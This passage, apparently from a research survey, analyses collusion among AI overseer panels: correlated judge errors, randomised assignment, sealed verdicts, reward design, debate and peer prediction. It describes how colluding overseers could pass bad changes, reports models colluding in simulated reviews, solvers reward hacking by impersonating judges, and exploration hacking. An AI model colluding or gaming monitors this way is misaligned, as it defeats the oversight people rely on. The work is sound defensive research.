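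But no threshold removes a shared error. In Li and Hai's model, the error rate of a majority vote approaches Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ) as a panel of similar judges grows. Here p is each judge's accuracy, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores assumed to lie behind the votes. Li and Hai measured ρ at about 0.6 between model families. At that value, even an infinitely large panel of judges who are each right 80% of the time would be wrong in about 14% of cases.

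Counting approvals also treats them all as equally informative, which is a mistake if the designer knows that some overseers depend on the same thing. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, borrows a remedy from distributed computing, where engineers plan for groups of machines that fail together. The designer lists the sets of overseers that may all fail on the same case. This list is called a fail-prone system, and any smaller group within a listed set may also fail together. The panel approves only if no listed set contains all the approvers. If the list is right, at least one approver has not failed, and its approval can be trusted.

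Suppose six judges check a payment. A, B and C all read the invoice, D reads the company's record of the supplier, E reads the supplier's website, and F reads the purchase order. The list has four sets: {A, B, C}, {D}, {E} and {F}. If the invoice is false, A, B and C may all approve a bad payment. If no one else approves, the panel refuses the payment because all three belong to one listed set. Now suppose the payment is good but the invoice is illegible, so A, B and C reject the payment. D, E and F approve it, and it goes through because no listed set contains all three.

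No simple count of votes handles both cases. Requiring three approvals would let the bad payment through, and requiring four would block the good one. Here the designer could fix the count by giving A, B and C a third of a vote each. Zanolini shows that with more complicated lists, such as when judges share both models and documents, there may be no weights that work.

If two listed sets together contain the whole panel, no rule can both stop every bad payment and pass every good one. This is because one set might approve a payment while the other rejects it, and the designer could not tell which set had failed.

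Designers can write the list by starting from the causes of failure. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, ask designers to name each event that could make several overseers fail and to trace it back to any common origin. Two records that a company copies from the same database count as one source. For a code review panel, the causes might include a shared model, a misleading test report and a faulty search tool. The overseers that each cause could affect form one set on the list. If all the judges rely on a single test report, the set for that report is the whole panel, and the designer needs more evidence before any voting rule can help.

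### Zanolini's test with payments

Zanolini tested this approach on invented payments. Four small open models each read three sources separately, making twelve overseers: the invoice, the company's record of the supplier and the supplier's website. Attackers tried either to get a bad payment through or to block a good one. Zanolini pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the criteria for success before querying any model.

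A pilot study failed its main test. Zanolini put every set of overseers that had failed together on one list, and two of the sets covered the whole panel. Overseers that approved a bad payment together had all read the same source, but the sets that blocked a good payment included readers of several sources. Zanolini therefore made a separate list for each kind of mistake and registered new predictions for a second study, with 6,560 new items.

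The new rule approved a payment if the approvers had read at least two different sources. It blocked 0.9% of correct payments (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.8%). The best vote-counting rule, which gave more weight to overseers that had been accurate in training, blocked 7.4% (3.7% to 11.2%), and an ordinary majority vote blocked 57.1%. The new rule and the weighted vote each let through 0.1% of bad payments. All these rates include payments under attack, so they don't predict how often the rules would block payments in normal use.

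The panel failed the pre-registered worst-case test, which required that no set from the first list and no set from the second together include every overseer. One attack led ten of the twelve overseers to block correct payments, and the two that still approved had both read the invoice. Those two might also approve a bad payment that matched a false invoice. The votes would be the same in both cases, so no rule for combining them could decide both correctly. As the protocol required, Zanolini reports the negative result that no rule over these twelve overseers is both safe and reliable against every attack in the study.

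Adding a thirteenth overseer, an ordinary program that compared the payment's details with the company's record, solved the problem for the attacks in the study. With it on the panel, the worst-case condition held, and the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best count. This part was also pre-registered.

The evidence for counting sources is good but applies more narrowly than the headline figures suggest. Zanolini built the test so that a problem in one source could reach only the overseers that read it, which favours a rule based on sources. In a further test that was not pre-registered, Zanolini replayed some of the pilot's attacks on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These models erred every time the source they read contained false payment details, but the other attacks did not mislead them. With these models and one false source out of three,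 a simple two-out-of-three vote did as well as the two-source rule. Counting sources helps most when some overseers are much easier to mislead than others. The study also used payments, which have account numbers and amounts that anyone can check against a record. It did not test tasks that call for judgment, as code review often does.

### What a coalition changes

When combining verdicts, a designer can treat a coalition like any other set of overseers that fail together. If the designer knows that A and D collude, the designer adds {A, D} to the list of such sets, and approval from those two alone is no longer enough. The rule is the same whether A and D coordinate or merely share a blind spot, although the difference matters for what the designer does next.

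The designer may not know about the coalition. The other sets follow from facts the designer can look up, such as which model each judge runs on and which document it reads, but members of a coalition may have none of these in common. If A and D, which read different sources, secretly agree to pass a bad payment, the two-source rule approves it. Testing the judges on known cases may not help either, because colluders can answer those honestly and coordinate only on their target cases.

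One precaution is to require more than the list demands. Zanolini also tested a rule that approves a payment only if, for each source, at least two approvers read a different one. The rule was designed to guard against a single stray error on top of a bad source, but it would also stop one colluder who joined the readers of that source. It let through no bad payments but blocked 13.2% of correct ones, compared with 0.9% for the basic rule. Protecting against a larger coalition would probably block even more correct payments.

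Once a coalition is large enough, no rule helps. If D, E and F can collude, they and A, B and C make up the whole panel of six, and the designer can no longer tell whether a false invoice misled A, B and C or the other three conspired. An ordinary fact-checking program helps because it cannot collude, though a false record can still mislead it. Otherwise the designer has to keep coalitions small, for example by drawing each panel at random from a larger pool so that colluders rarely serve together.

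## Assigning cases and limiting what overseers know of each other

A coalition can corrupt a case only if enough of its members sit on the panel that decides it. Academic conferences face the same problem, because members of a reviewer ring must be assigned each other's papers before they can praise them. Rings are hard to detect afterwards, so it is worth making these assignments difficult to get. In a 2024 study of bidding, Jecmen and colleagues found that simulated colluders could get assigned up to 30% of one another's papers while evading every detection method tested.

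### Randomised assignment

Conferences usually assign papers with software that gives each pair of reviewer and paper a similarity score, based on the reviewer's past work and bids, and picks the assignment with the highest total score. A reviewer can often secure a particular paper by bidding for it and against everything else.

Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, proposed assigning reviewers to papers partly at random. The organisers set a cap, Q, on the probability that any given reviewer gets any given paper. Within that cap, software chooses the probability for each reviewer-paper pair that maximises the expected total similarity, which is the sum over all pairs of similarity times probability. Each paper's probabilities must add up to the number of reviews it needs, and no reviewer's probabilities may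 add up to more than their workload. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. With 2.2 million pairs, the whole method took 41 seconds.

For example, suppose a case needs one overseer, and the three candidates have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The usual method always picks the first. If each candidate's chance of getting the case is capped at 50%, the first two each get it half the time, and expected similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.85. A candidate that inflates its score to 1 still gets the case only half the time.

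The software then draws an assignment, deciding the overseer-case pairs jointly because drawing each one separately could leave one case with no overseer and another with two. It finds a loop of undecided pairs and shifts probability around it until at least one pair reaches 0 or 1. It picks the direction of the shift at random, with odds that keep each pair's probability unchanged on average, and repeats until it has decided every pair. If overseers A and B each have a 50% chance of getting each of two cases, one coin toss decides who gets which.

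On data from a 2018 machine learning conference, a 50% cap kept 90.8% of the maximum similarity. Jecmen and colleagues also simulated a reviewer who bid for one paper and against all the others. Under the usual method, the reviewer with the eighth-highest similarity to the paper never got it without bidding but always got it with these bids. The hundredth-ranked reviewer got it more than a quarter of the time with the same bids. The cap limited the success rate to at most 50%.

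Similarity only predicts expertise, so these figures do not show how much worse the reviews would be. The cap also limits each reviewer separately, but the greater danger on a panel of three is that two colluders both get seats and outvote the third. Finding the best assignment under arbitrary limits on pairs of reviewers is computationally intractable. But Jecmen and colleagues give an efficient method for the case where reviewers fall into separate groups and no two members of a group may review the same paper. With randomly drawn groups of 15, this rule caused no further loss of similarity, and with three very large groups it caused a further loss of 0.9%. A designer of AI panels could use model families as the groups.

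### Rules against reciprocal reviewing

In *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences*, Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues (2022) describe the rules they used to assign reviewers at the 2021 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Their software subtracted points from an assignment if two reviewers who had bid on each other's papers were assigned to review them, or if past co-authors were assigned to the same paper. The organisers also divided the world into five regions, and the software added points when a paper's reviewers came from different regions. They used penalties and rewards because a strict ban would have left some papers without qualified reviewers.

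These rules, together with one that favoured experienced reviewers, lowered the average match score by 2.04%. The rule against reciprocal reviewing lowered it by only 0.01% by itself, and the limits on co-authors and regions lowered it by about 1% each. In a rerun on the conference's data, the new software still produced 42 reciprocal assignments, compared with 22 from the previous year's software, which had no rule against them. Leyton-Brown and colleagues think this is because the new software gave more weight to bids, which the reciprocal rule did not fully offset.

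AAAI has since tightened its rules. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2026 conference combined penalties like these with a cap on assignment probabilities. In the first round of reviewing, this kept 97.2% of the best possible match quality. Compared with the usual method, it cut reciprocal assignments based on bids from 950 to zero, and pairs of past co-authors assigned to review the same paper from 1,028 to 158. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, by the same team, explains that the software is also designed to keep similar reviewers apart during the random draw. If two reviewers from one region each have a 50% chance of getting a paper, a single coin toss can decide which of them gets it, whereas separate tosses would assign it to both a quarter of the time.

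In August 2026, AAAI (2026) announced that it had received reports of bidding pacts for the next conference. It banned reciprocal assignments that result from mutual bids in the main rounds, heavily penalized other reciprocal assignments, and promised to audit the reviews from any that remained.

The counts above measure how many opportunities for collusion the rules removed, but not how much collusion they prevented, since many reviewers who bid on each other's papers are honest. A ring of three can also get around a ban on pairs reviewing each other if A reviews B, B reviews C and C reviews A. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein, 2022) proves that assignments without any short cycles always exist in some realistic settings, and offers a fast method that finds good ones in practice.

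These rules matter for AI agents that review each other's work, like Cahyono's pairs. A designer could arrange 20 such agents in a random circle and have each one review the next agent's work. A favour would then have to pass through all 20 agents before returning to the one that started it. If the designer reshuffles the circle, the software should also check recent cases, because otherwise A could review B's work today and B could review A's tomorrow.

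### What goes wrong when overseers choose their cases

Random assignment protects a large pool better than a small one. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, work out by how much. Suppose a paper has R reviewers, drawn at random from a pool of A people that includes the author, and m of the others are the author's allies. The expected number of allies among the reviewers is

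E = Rm/(A − 1),

and the chance of getting at least one ally lies between 1 − e^(−E) and E. When E is small, doubling the pool roughly halves this chance. In their simulations, a ring of 20 among 10,000 reviewers got only 0.243% of its papers accepted through collusion.

Bidding removes this protection. If the conference grants each ally's bid with probability π and then fills the remaining places at random, the chance of getting at least one ally is at least 1 − (1 − π)^m, however large the pool is. When the simulated conference granted 30% of allies' bids, the ring of 20 got 71.0% of its papers accepted through collusion. To keep the chance of an allied reviewer below 10%, the conference could grant no more than 0.55% of allies' bids.

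Li and colleagues chose the 30% rate themselves, so the result depends on how often colluders actually get the papers they bid for. In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a conference with 100 papers and 140 reviewers, all played by a language model. They instructed some reviewers to form rings of two or three and bid for their partners' papers, then reran the same conference with everyone honest. The colluders got 62% to 64% of the assignments they wanted, compared with 18% to 23% when they bid honestly. Between 72% and 77% of the target papers went to at least one ring member, compared with 28% to 30% under honest bidding.

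Those ring members scored the papers about two points higher, out of ten, than honest reviewers of the same papers did. Across the whole conference, the average review score rose by only 0.13 points when about a fifth of the reviewers with papers of their own colluded. In Zhou and colleagues' software, the strongest bid added 4 to a reviewer's match score, while expertise could add at most 1. Colluders would probably do less well at a conference that relied less on bids.

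An AI panel has a bidding system whenever overseers can influence which cases they get, for example by claiming cases from a shared queue or reporting their confidence before the software assigns a case. It is safer for the designer to judge which overseers are qualified from their results on cases with known answers, then choose among those at random. Even without bids, colluders can exploit software that matches papers to reviewers by their text, as Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2025) show in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*. Similarly, if software assigned code reviewers by topic, a coding agent could word its changes to attract a particular reviewer.

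### How often a coalition controls a random panel

Suppose 4 of 20 overseers collude and the designer draws a panel of three at random. Of the 1,140 possible panels, 96 have two colluders (6 possible pairs × 16 other overseers) and 4 have three. The colluders therefore have a majority on 100 panels, or 8.8%. On a random panel of five, they have a majority 3.2% of the time.

The risk is much greater if the coalition is a whole model family, because one family can make up a large part of the pool.

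| Colluders among 20 overseers | Colluding majority on a panel of three | Colluding majority on a panel of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 8.8% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 34.4% | 29.6% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 12 | 65.6% | 70.4% |

A larger panel lowers the chance of a colluding majority only if colluders make up less than half of the pool. Adding overseers to the pool can also lower it, but only if the coalition doesn't grow too. With 4 colluders among 100 overseers, the chance of a colluding majority on a panel of three falls to 0.4%. But expanding the pool by running more copies of the same models also expands any coalition made up of one model family. If that family still makes up a fifth of the pool, 20 of the 100 overseers are colluders, and the chance is 10.1%.

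Limiting each three-member panel to one overseer per model family prevents any family from holding a majority. The rule slightly helps a coalition that spans families, though. If the 20 overseers come from four families of five, with one colluder in each family, the rule raises the chance of a colluding majority from 8.8% to 10.4%. This still seems a good trade, since there is better evidence that models in one family behave alike than that models from different families would conspire.

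The voting rule also affects the risk. If approval has to be unanimous and four of 20 overseers collude, they can get a bad case approved on only 0.4% of panels of three. However, at least one colluder sits on 51% of panels and can block a good case there.

All these figures assume that the draw is random and final. If a coding agent can resubmit a rejected change and get a new panel each time, it has a better than even chance of drawing a colluding majority within eight attempts. Resubmitted work should therefore go back to the same panel. Letting overseers request cases does even more damage. Suppose each of the four colluders can request a seat on a panel of three, and the software grants each request with a probability of 30% and fills any remaining seats at random. The colluders then have a majority 49% of the time, and enlarging the pool could not bring this below 35%.

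The main drawback of a random draw is that the panel may lose expertise. A 50% cap on a panel of three requires at least six qualified overseers, and a specialised case may not have that many. In Chen's experiments, panels that mixed strong and weak models often did worse than their best member alone, so the pool should contain only overseers of similar accuracy. The loss of expertise may be smaller for AI overseers than for researchers, because one general model can review many kinds of work, but none of these studies measured it.

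### Sealed verdicts

Besides deciding which overseers meet, a designer can limit what they learn about each other. Auction designers do this with bidders. In an open ascending auction, firms can see each other's bids as the price rises. *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer, 2002) argues that this helps them collude, because they can use early bids to signal how to divide what is for sale and can quickly punish a firm that breaks the agreement. In a sealed-bid auction, each firm makes one secret offer, so a cartel member can outbid the others and win before they find out.

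Regulators sometimes restrict published prices for the same reason. Idowu and colleagues describe a European case in which container shipping companies signalled future price increases through public announcements. The European Commission imposed no fine but required the companies to stop publishing non-binding price intentions, which left each company less certain of what the others would do.

Secrecy also has a drawback in auctions. *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* weighs the risk of collusion against a common argument that disclosing information during an auction raises the seller's revenue. Bidders who see other bids learn something about what the item is worth, just as overseers can learn something about a case from each other's verdicts.

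Each overseer on a panel can record its verdict and reasons before it sees anyone else's, as in a sealed-bid auction. This stops later overseers from copying earlier ones, which the company with the code review panel rated as its most likely threat. It does not stop overseers from guessing what the others will choose, as the models in Aharon and colleagues' games did. Showing each overseer the options in a different order would at least stop them from reaching the same verdict by all picking the first option listed.

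Sealing the verdicts also stops overseers from correcting each other. If one judge finds the SQL injection and two miss it, a vote lets the change through, while in a discussion the first judge could point to the faulty line. At AAAI's 2021 conference, reviewers first wrote their own reviews, then read each other's, discussed the paper and revised their reviews if they wished. A designer can do the same and require any overseer that changes its verdict to name the evidence that changed it, so that the record shows who persuaded whom.

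The final vote can also be sealed, so that an overseer that had agreed to approve a bad change could reject it without its partners finding out. Klemperer suggests a similar combination for auctions, with open bidding until two firms remain and then sealed offers.

### Hidden identities

An overseer that cannot tell who wrote the work, or who else is on the panel, will find it hard to favour a partner. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents pseudonyms that change over time, so that they cannot form stable partnerships.

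An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that a model's verdicts can change when it knows it belongs to a group. In a simulated conference, language models reviewed papers that competed with their own, and the prompt gave them the option of scoring a rival's paper lower than it deserved. Li and colleagues also told some of the models that they belonged to an alliance of five. DeepSeek models in an alliance took the option 75% of the time, compared with 12% for those outside one.

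Much of this difference came from the alliance's shared goal, since weakening rivals helped all five members. But when members were told to count only their own papers, they still took the option 39% of the time. Qwen models showed a smaller difference, 26% compared with 15%. These prompts described the alliance openly, so the effect might be weaker if an overseer only recognised that a colleague was a copy of itself.

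Hiding identities also has drawbacks. An overseer can no longer give more weight to another with a better track record, although the designer can still do this when combining the verdicts. To audit the panel, the designer needs a private record of which model used each pseudonym. Masking is often incomplete, because a model may recognise another's style. Rewording the work would help hide the style but could remove or introduce a flaw, especially in code.

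### Restricted channels and memory

Agents in *COLOSSEUM* talked more collusively when they had a private channel, so a panel should have no private channels. All messages can go through a log that the designer reads. Idowu and colleagues also recommend limiting messages to information that the task requires. In code review, each message could be a form with fields for the line number, the flaw and the evidence for it.

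Overseers might still signal through the timing or order of their messages. The software can prevent the simplest signals of this kind by releasing all messages together in random order. But requiring messages to follow a strict form may keep overseers from raising unusual concerns, and it hinders legitimate cooperation as well as collusion. Idowu and colleagues warn that such restrictions can also make it harder for an agent to report collusion it is part of. Each overseer should therefore have a channel to the designer that the other overseers cannot read.

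An overseer that starts every case without memory of earlier ones cannot return a favour or punish a defector. Random panels already make repeated dealings rare. With panels of three drawn from 20 overseers, any given pair serves together on only 1.6% of cases. A designer who wants to keep some memory can follow another suggestion from Idowu and colleagues and give overseers only delayed or aggregated feedback, such as a monthly accuracy score instead of the votes on each case.

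An overseer without memory cannot learn from its mistakes. If it discovers that a testing tool gives false results, it may still trust it on the next case. The designer can check such lessons and add them to every overseer's instructions, but this takes work. Short, separate sessions also scatter evidence of patterns that span many cases, so the designer needs complete logs that the overseers cannot read or change.

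Sealing the verdicts is probably the easiest of these changes to make to the company's code review panel, but the panel's judges would still earn points for matching the final decision.

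## Rewarding overseers so that breaking a coalition pays

Under that rule, a judge that rejects a bad change after its colleagues have agreed to pass it loses points for being right. The company could instead reward correct verdicts on known-answer items, which are cases whose correct verdict it already knows. A judge would then gain by voting against its colleagues when they are wrong. They might retaliate on later cases, so the gain has to outweigh what the judge loses afterwards.

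### When a coalition holds

The condition that kept two sellers colluding also applies to overseers, with points per case in place of profit per period. A member of a coalition earns C points per case while the coalition lasts, D on the case where it defects, and P per case once its partners punish it. With δ again standing for the weight it gives to the next case relative to this one, the coalition holds if

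δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

With D = 3, C = 2 and P = 1, the threshold is 1/2, so an overseer that gives the next case less than half the weight of the current one will defect.

The table shows how different measures raise the threshold.

| Measure | D | C | P | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Limit on punishment by partners | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 10% chance of a 5-point penalty for colluding | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
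| 2-point bounty for reporting the coalition | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| All of these | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 |

A threshold of 1 means that no coalition can hold, because δ is always below 1.

Overseers may accuse honest colleagues to collect a bounty for reporting collusion, so the designer should pay only for evidence that someone can check, such as a message proposing collusion. Colluding overseers could also take turns reporting each other and share the bounties. To prevent this, the penalties on the other members of the coalition should add up to more than the bounty.

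Competition authorities depend heavily on insiders. In practice, American courts want evidence that firms communicated, and unusual prices alone rarely suffice (Chassang and Ortner, 2022, *Regulating Collusion*). Leniency programmes therefore offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. In 2016, the European Commission fined a cartel of European truck makers €2.93 billion, but one member, MAN, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel (Idowu and colleagues).

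Because only the first member to confess gets immunity, each member risks being penalized if another confesses before it does. Suppose a coalition of two is worth 3 points to each member as long as both stay silent, the penalty for collusion is 10 points, and an audit has a 10% chance of uncovering it. A silent member expects to gain 2 points if its partner also stays silent, but loses 10 if its partner confesses. Confessing first brings 0, so a member does better to confess if it thinks the chance of its partner confessing is above one in six.

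Idowu and colleagues propose the same arrangement for AI agents, with smaller rewards for late or partial disclosures. They also suggest adding agents whose objective rewards reporting collusion. They note that paying informants a share of the fines seems to have brought US financial regulators many more good tips.

On penalties, Idowu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chica and colleagues in which simulated platforms set prices by Q-learning. The platforms learned to collude, but a penalty for pricing above the market average reduced the collusion, and a large penalty almost eliminated it. The penalty applied while the platforms were learning, and penalties can fail against collusion that has already formed. False alarms also weaken penalties. If the detector in the table's example also penalised honest behaviour 2% of the time, D and P would each fall by 0.1, lowering the threshold from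 0.75 to 0.70.

There is good evidence from public works contracts for a less obvious measure, limiting how severely a coalition can punish defectors. Firms that rig bids can punish a defector with a price war, bidding so low on later contracts that it earns little. A minimum price limits how low they can bid. Chassang and Ortner (2019), in *Collusion in Auctions with Constrained Bids*, studied auctions from 2007 to 2016 in Japan's Ibaraki prefecture and found that after several cities introduced minimum prices, winning bids above the minimum fell.

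If firms were competing, a minimum price should leave their bids in that range unchanged or raise them. The fall therefore suggests that firms had been colluding and that fear of punishment had held the cartel together. The effect was also stronger among firms that bid often, which were the most likely cartel members.

Overseers on a panel can punish one another if they rate each other, review each other's work or vote on who stays. A designer can remove these powers, or guarantee a minimum score to any overseer that dissents.

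### Paying more than silence is worth

A judge may also collude with the system it judges. Economists have studied this problem in firms, where a supervisor might hide a worker's poor performance in return for a favour. Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analysed collusion-proof contracts, which set pay so that the supervisor and worker never gain from such a deal. The employer works out the most the worker could offer for silence and pays the supervisor at least that much for reporting.

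Suppose a coding agent gains G points when a flaw goes unreported, and can pass on a share k of that gain to the judge as favours. The judge's reward for reporting a flaw must then be at least kG. If the agent gains 4 points and can pass on half, the reward has to be at least 2. The designer can lower this minimum by reducing what the agent gains from a single approval, or by making favours harder to return, which hidden identities and random assignment both do.

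An AI judge should have to prove each flaw it reports before it is rewarded, because it can invent flaws, whereas the supervisor in Tirole's model can only hide evidence. For an SQL injection, the judge could supply an input that makes the database run an attacker's command. Many other flaws are harder to prove, and rewarding the judge for reporting them without proof encourages false reports.

*Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) studies colluders who keep secrets from each other. Each may lie about how much a deal is worth to it, which makes the deal harder to arrange. This is probably less of an obstacle for copies of one model, since each can predict much of what the others want.

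A second auditor can reduce the reward that the judge needs. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, considered a firm with an internal auditor who may collude with the manager and an external auditor who will not. The firm can use the external auditor to check the internal one, but doesn't have to do so every time. If a second overseer rechecks a share q of the judge's approvals and the judge loses F points for each flaw it hid, the reward only needs to be kG − qF. In the example above, rechecking 20% of approvals with a 5-point penalty cuts the reward from 2 points to 1, and a 10-point penalty cuts it to zero.

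This works only if the second overseer stays out of the deal and can see the flaw. A copy of the first overseer is a poor choice because it is more likely to join the deal and to miss the flaw. A model from another developer, a person or an ordinary testing program would be better.

### What debate's rewards rule out

Debate is meant to remove the incentive to collude without offering a bounty. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents on a zero-sum game, in which each gains exactly what the other loses.

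When one debater's win is the other's loss, the two can't gain jointly from the verdict of a single debate. Over many debates, though, they could take turns winning and avoid pointing out the worst flaws in each other's arguments. If they are equally good, each would also win half the time by debating honestly, so taking turns wouldn't reduce their wins on average.

Taking turns losing also gains the debaters nothing. C and P are both half a win per debate and D is a whole win, so the threshold is 1. Points alone therefore cannot sustain the deal, because a debater whose turn it is to lose does better by winning.

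A small benefit from outside the game changes this. Suppose hiding flaws is worth a tenth of a win to each debater in every debate, perhaps because they are copies that prefer the same outcome. The formula then gives a threshold of 0.8, but the exact figure is 0.87 because the debater due to lose has to wait for its next win. Debaters that are patient enough could keep taking turns, though this would leave a pattern the designer can test for.

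Changing the reward can also let both debaters in a single debate gain by cooperating. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* argues that the zero-sum reward is critical and that changes which seem helpful may break debate. For example, if both debaters lose points when a debate is inconclusive, a debater that notices a flaw may keep quiet because pointing it out could leave the judge undecided.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a zero-sum reward. The model played both a solver and a critic that argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, r, and the critic's was 1 − r.

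Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Late in training, almost all its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak. Accuracy reached 77.3% when the solver was trained on the true answers. Preliminary versions that allowed draws, or used a critic that did not train alongside the solver, did no better than versions without a critic. This is consistent with the argument for a strict zero-sum reward, although the paper gives few details of those runs.

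Some recent designs make the agents partners on purpose. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) attributes fake evidence and overconfident claims to competition between debaters, and proposes that both debaters aim to reduce the judge's uncertainty about the right answer. In *The Alignment Waltz* (2025), one agent answers users and another gives it feedback, and both aim to keep the answers safe without refusing too often. These designs may well produce better discussions, but they assume that the designer can reward the shared goal itself. If the reward comes from a judge that the agents can fool, both agents gain by fooling it.

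Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keeps the debaters as rivals but is designed for arguments that contain a flaw neither can find. The prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover picks one and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach a question that a person can judge. The prover gains points when it correctly identifies the direction of an error, and the estimator loses the same number. An estimator that cannot find the flaw can still protect its score by giving the claims low probabilities.

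Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover answers almost all questions correctly when the game reaches a particular kind of equilibrium. The proof assumes that the prover can answer its own smaller claims and that tiny changes in their probabilities do not affect the conclusion. It also assumes that the estimator responds to the prover in a way that earns the estimator nearly as many points as possible. An estimator that is lenient toward the prover breaks that last assumption. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the prover's average reward to tell whether training has succeeded, but a lenient estimator would raise that reward too.

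*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. One requirement is that neither debater could earn more by changing its policy, meaning the way it behaves across all debates. Taking turns to win fails this test if only points matter, because either debater could earn more by never losing on purpose.

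However, training might not discover this. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain highly rewarded strategies so that training does not reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it wants to keep hidden. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a reliable safeguard against this a major gap. One of their suggestions is to hold one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back.

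*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even honest debaters can disclose unwanted information through the transcript while following the rules of the task. A zero-sum reward does not stop debaters who share another aim from using the transcript to coordinate.

### Paying for agreement when nobody knows the answer

Known-answer items are expensive, and nobody knows the answer to some questions. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, rewards people by comparing their reports with one another's. An honest report helps predict another honest observer's report, so it can earn a reward even if nobody learns the truth.

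The simplest version rewards two judges whenever they agree. Judges can then get the maximum reward by approving everything without reading it. A better rule scores how often two judges agree on the same case, minus how often one judge's verdict on one case matches the other's verdict on a different case. The subtraction removes agreement that comes from a general habit of approving.

Suppose half the cases are good and half are bad, and each judge is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two judges agree on the same case with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Their verdicts on different cases match half the time, so they earn 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. Judges that always approve match every time, whether the cases are the same or different, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0.

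But the judges could also follow some irrelevant feature, such as whether the change has an even number of lines. If half the cases have that feature, the judges always agree on the same case and agree half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.5, almost three times the honest score.

This coalition needs no threats to hold together. If one judge becomes honest while the other still follows the feature, both earn 0, so neither gains by leaving on its own. Honest judging is also stable, since a judge that switches to the feature alone earns 0 instead of 0.18. Following the feature earns a judge more than honest judging once its partner follows it on more than 26% of cases. The rule also rewards shared errors. Two copies that are each right 80% of the time and always make the same mistakes also earn 0.5, so a designer should compare judges that differ in model and evidence.

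Adding known-answer items can give a judge a reason to leave a coalition. If a correct verdict on such an item earns 0.5 and a wrong one loses 0.5, an honest judge averages 0.3 and one that follows the feature averages 0. A judge whose partner follows the feature then gains by becoming honest if known-answer items make up more than 62.5% of the weight in its score and it cannot tell which items these are. That is a large share, but a few items could supply it if each is weighted heavily.

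More sophisticated rules have the same basic problem. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that honesty is only one of many stable outcomes of Miller and colleagues' method, and that uninformative reports can earn rewards at least as high as honest ones. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) notes that few methods create good incentives without assumptions about what each participant knows.

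#### Tests on language models

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, tested a rule much like the one above. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify whether two responses came from the same source, such as an article that both summarise. The score is the share of same-source pairs it identifies plus the share of different-source pairs it identifies, minus 1. If the model labelled a pair "same source" exactly when two judges' verdicts agreed, the score would equal the agreement score in the example.

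Robertson and Koyejo measured how well the scores separated pairs of faithful responses from pairs in which one response was manipulative or lazy. They used AUROC, the probability that a random faithful pair scores higher than a random pair of the other kind, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC was 0.70 to 0.77 on translation and summarisation but only 0.54 on reviews of scientific papers, the task closest to a panel's work.

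When Robertson and Koyejo added meaningless patterns to the responses in one summarisation task, scores rose slightly, but AUROC stayed above 0.70. Their guarantee against gaming covers agents that only alter their own honest response. It does not cover agents that all add the same irrelevant information, such as judges that all follow the number of lines. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge this gap and did not test agents that deliberately exploit it.

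Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train models. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after reading another participant's answer. The second participant scores higher the more its answer improves the prediction. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it with these scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking that expert, or a 7-billion-parameter model, to rate the answers directly worked less well.

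The results varied widely by model and subject. Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive copies of the same participant in 36 pairings of expert and participant. The honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing. The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 across mathematics subjects and close to zero in the humanities.

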